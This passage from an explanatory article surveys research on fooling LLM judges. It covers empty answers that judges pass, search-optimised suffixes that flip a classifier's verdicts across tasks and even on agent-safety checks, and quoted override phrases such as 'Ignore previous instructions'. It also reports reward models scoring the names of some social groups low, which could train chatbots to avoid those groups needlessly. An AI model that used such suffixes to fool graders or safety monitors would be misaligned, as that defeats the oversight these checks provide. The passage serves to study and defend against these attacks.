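| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The averages combine rates that differ widely between tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 0.7% of the empty responses on a set of questions from many subjects but 28.2% on mathematics competition problems. Much stronger models have replaced all of these judges, so the rates are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026. However, the weakness has not disappeared. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding a colon made Jev accept wrong answers.

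Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) passed the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.10). Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters agreed well with GPT-4o and passed few empty responses, but the rate of false passes rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of pattern. Judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of checking the response, and larger models do so more. A judge whose own answer matches the reference answer may then mark the response correct even though it is empty.

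An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They removed the question from the prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, false passes fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. There must be another cause for the reasoning questions, perhaps that the reference answers are long and open-ended, which makes a mismatch less obvious.

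### One phrase for many tasks

Jev, which the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026, is well suited to studying transfer between tasks. A developer gives it a question with a fixed set of answers, and it returns only a probability for each answer. The question and the text to classify go into separate fields, so an outsider, such as the sender of an email, can change the text but not the question.

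Liu and colleagues first tested plain commands, adding instructions such as "Please output no" and "Ignore previous instructions" to emails and asking Jev whether each email mentioned a machine learning course. No correct answer changed in 10,240 paired tests, even when the added text imitated the format of Jev's own answers. The tests were less varied than their total might suggest, because it includes repeated queries and four versions of the question. For example, 1,920 of the tests come from 40 emails. But five of the commands also failed on all 11 of the other datasets, so the result is convincing for commands of this kind.

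The researchers then searched automatically for short suffixes, using the probabilities that Jev returned as a guide. They found one suffix for each of nine datasets and added it to documents not used in the search. Jev had correctly answered "yes" for all of these documents with a probability of at least 0.8. The suffixes changed the answer to "no" for 114 of 264 documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none. The rate ranged from 10% on two datasets to 67% on patents. A defence that stops every known command can therefore fail against text that an attacker has optimised against the model.

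To keep the correct labels unchanged, Liu and colleagues banned suffixes containing words that name the subject of the question. When the question was whether a news item was about sport, the suffix could not contain "sport", "team" or "league". An article about a football match is still about sport after a few words that don't mention the subject are added. The rule would not work for sentiment, where almost any added comment could change the correct label, so the researchers left film reviews out of their totals.

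The rule is good for long documents but less certain for the shortest texts. In one dataset, Jev had to decide whether questions averaging 15 tokens were about a person. A suffix nearly as long as the question could make the question unclear. Human readers could check whether this happens, but removing that dataset would change the overall result very little.

Slight changes to the suffixes usually destroyed their effect. In a second run, the original suffixes flipped 122 of the 264 documents, but the same words in random order flipped none. Jev's errors therefore depend on the order of the added words, which would make no difference in a linear classifier because the words' weights add up to the same total. Many suffixes contained a word for the negative answer. Deleting that word also reduced the flips to zero, and replacing it with its opposite left only 3%.

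Liu and colleagues conclude that Jev responds to a pattern of words rather than following an instruction. The shuffling test is not enough to show this by itself, since shuffling the words of an instruction also destroys its meaning. The failure of the plain commands is better evidence, as is a test on five of the datasets in which Jev answered the same question in two formats in a single request. The suffixes often flipped its answer when it judged whether a statement was true, but when it chose between named options, it was still right about all 150 documents. A model that obeyed the suffix would probably have changed both answers.

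To test transfer, the researchers applied each suffix to the other eight datasets, which have different questions. Across the 72 pairs of suffix and dataset, the suffixes flipped an average of 18% of documents. They flipped at least half in 11 pairs, but less than a fifth in 51. The researchers had found one exceptional suffix by asking whether scientific papers were about computer science, and it flipped 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets, including news items about sport and patents about chemistry.

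This suffix accounts for about two fifths of all the flips in the transfer test, while pairs with other suffixes have an average flip rate of only about 12%. Most suffixes therefore transfer poorly, but an attacker needs only one that works. Even on its own dataset, this suffix flipped only 50% of unseen papers. Those papers are on average the longest documents in the nine datasets, and the suffix also did less well on court decisions, the next longest, at 45%. A suffix that the search has made strong enough to affect long documents may affect short ones more easily.

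Applications with different questions can share one model, so an attacker could search for a suffix on a task open to the public, then use it against an application they have never queried. Suffixes found by search also shifted Jev's verdicts on whether AI agents had behaved safely.

The evidence for this kind of transfer is still narrow, because it comes from one version of one model and all the flips went from "yes" to "no". Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found triggers that work across tasks, but in both, the researchers had access to the weights of the model they searched on.

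### Low scores for the names of groups

Reward models are judges that rate a chatbot's answers while developers train it. They learn from pairs of answers that people have compared. Their training usually treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that people prefer the first answer. If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the probability that people prefer A is 0.88.

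*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each scored every token in their vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. This resembles Xu and colleagues' test of every word in a classifier's vocabulary, except that here the token is the whole answer.

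One model gave its highest scores to "love" and "wonder", and another to "freedom". More worryingly, the first model scored "blacks" near the bottom, among slurs and words for violent crimes, and the second gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores, next to fragments of computer code. Judging by the published averages and variances, both words scored about 2.8 standard deviations below their model's mean.

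A low score does not by itself prove prejudice. "Homosexuals" is a strange answer to the question, and many people find both nouns offensive when they refer to people. A fairer test would compare them with words like "whites" and "heterosexuals", which are equally strange answers.

Further results suggest that the models give low scores to any mention of some groups. Christian and colleagues used a gradient search to find slightly longer answers with the lowest scores, and "Jews" appeared in the results for both the question about the greatest thing ever and the question about the worst. If the models had simply associated the group with bad things, the word would have scored highly as an answer to the second question.

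The other result comes from comparing the reward models' rankings with people's. On a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and ideas, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among more than 7,000 items. The reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models were not given. Many other items also ranked differently, with "Electronics", for example, nearly 3,900 places lower in the models' rankings. But the drop for "Black people" was one of the largest, and "Human sexual activity" fell almost as far, from 45th to 5,913th. A chatbot trained to be cautious might avoid both subjects.

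Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to associate certain groups' names with rejection because people who compare answers reject unsafe ones, and unsafe answers mention those groups unusually often. This is plausible, but developers document their training data too poorly for outsiders to check it. Dixon and colleagues give a similar explanation for false alarms around the word "gay".

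A chatbot trained with such a reward model might learn to avoid mentioning these groups, even where mentioning them would be helpful or kind. This harm would also differ from that of a biased moderation service, which flags comments people have written. However, the experiment did not test any chatbots, and one-word answers are very unlike the long ones that reward models normally score.

### Remedies tested on these models

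Retraining has worked well against empty answers. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 problems and kept only the first sentence of each, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 graded answers from earlier research. The table compares three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used as a judge.

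| Training | Average false passes (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None as a judge | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| 160,000 graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same answers plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary graded answers, though the extra examples removed most of the remaining errors. They did not make the judge too strict, since its agreement with human graders barely changed (a kappa of 0.90 with them and 0.91 without). None of the ten test responses was in the training data, and the judge learned to reject punctuation as well as openings. Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, could still be a problem.

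Training a model specifically to judge does not always prevent these errors. Another specialised judge in the same study passed a blank response 66.8% of the time on one set of mathematics questions. By contrast, when Raina and colleagues added their phrases to summaries assessed by a small model trained for that task, the overall score it gave fell from 0.80 to 0.73, as it should when irrelevant words are added. Only the fluency score rose, from 0.74 to 0.77.

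Having judges reason step by step did not reliably reduce false passes. Zhao and colleagues had each of two judges reason through a response five times, then took the majority verdict. The average false-pass rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger Qwen2.5 model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one. Leaving out the question helped more, but this is practical only where the reference answer is enough to mark the response.

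Raina and colleagues tried to detect their phrases with a perplexity filter and concluded that it was fairly effective. It did best with four-word phrases on chatbot replies, where it caught 85% of the altered texts and had an F1 score of 0.82. By my calculation from the published precision, it also flagged about 23% of the unaltered replies. For two-word phrases on summaries, its F1 score was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for a filter that flagged every text, since half of the test texts were altered. It flagged roughly 85% of the unaltered summaries.

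Switching a judge from absolute scores to comparisons protects it better against adversarial phrases but takes more queries. Ranking 16 summaries takes 16 queries with absolute scoring, but 240 if the judge compares every pair in both orders. Many tasks also don't involve comparison. A moderation system, for example, has to decide whether each comment is hateful.

Liu and colleagues tested adding a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev that the text was untrusted and to ignore any instructions in it. Overall, flips rose from 122 to 155 of the 264 documents. The warning reduced flips from 42 to 7 on four datasets but increased them from 80 to 148 on the other five. The researchers attribute the increase to words that the warning shares with the suffixes. Adding those words to the question seems to have completed the pattern that misleads the model.

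A developer could also ask Jev the same question in two formats and have a person review any disagreements. This would have caught many of the flips on those five datasets, but not on all the others. On a set of online forum posts, for example, the same suffix flipped 46% of the answers in both formats. An attacker who knew about the check could search for a suffix that flips answers in both formats.

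None of these tests compared how the judges treat different groups. More data is the closest thing to a tested remedy for bias in reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that models built on Llama start out favouring words about individual agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favour words about connection with others. Training on more human preferences reduced the difference, but in some models a large gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences. The study did not cover the names of social groups. If those names score low because they appear mostly in rejected answers, collecting more preferences in the same way could reinforce the problem. A more direct test would be to add good answers that mention the groups to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did with harmless texts for toxicity classifiers.
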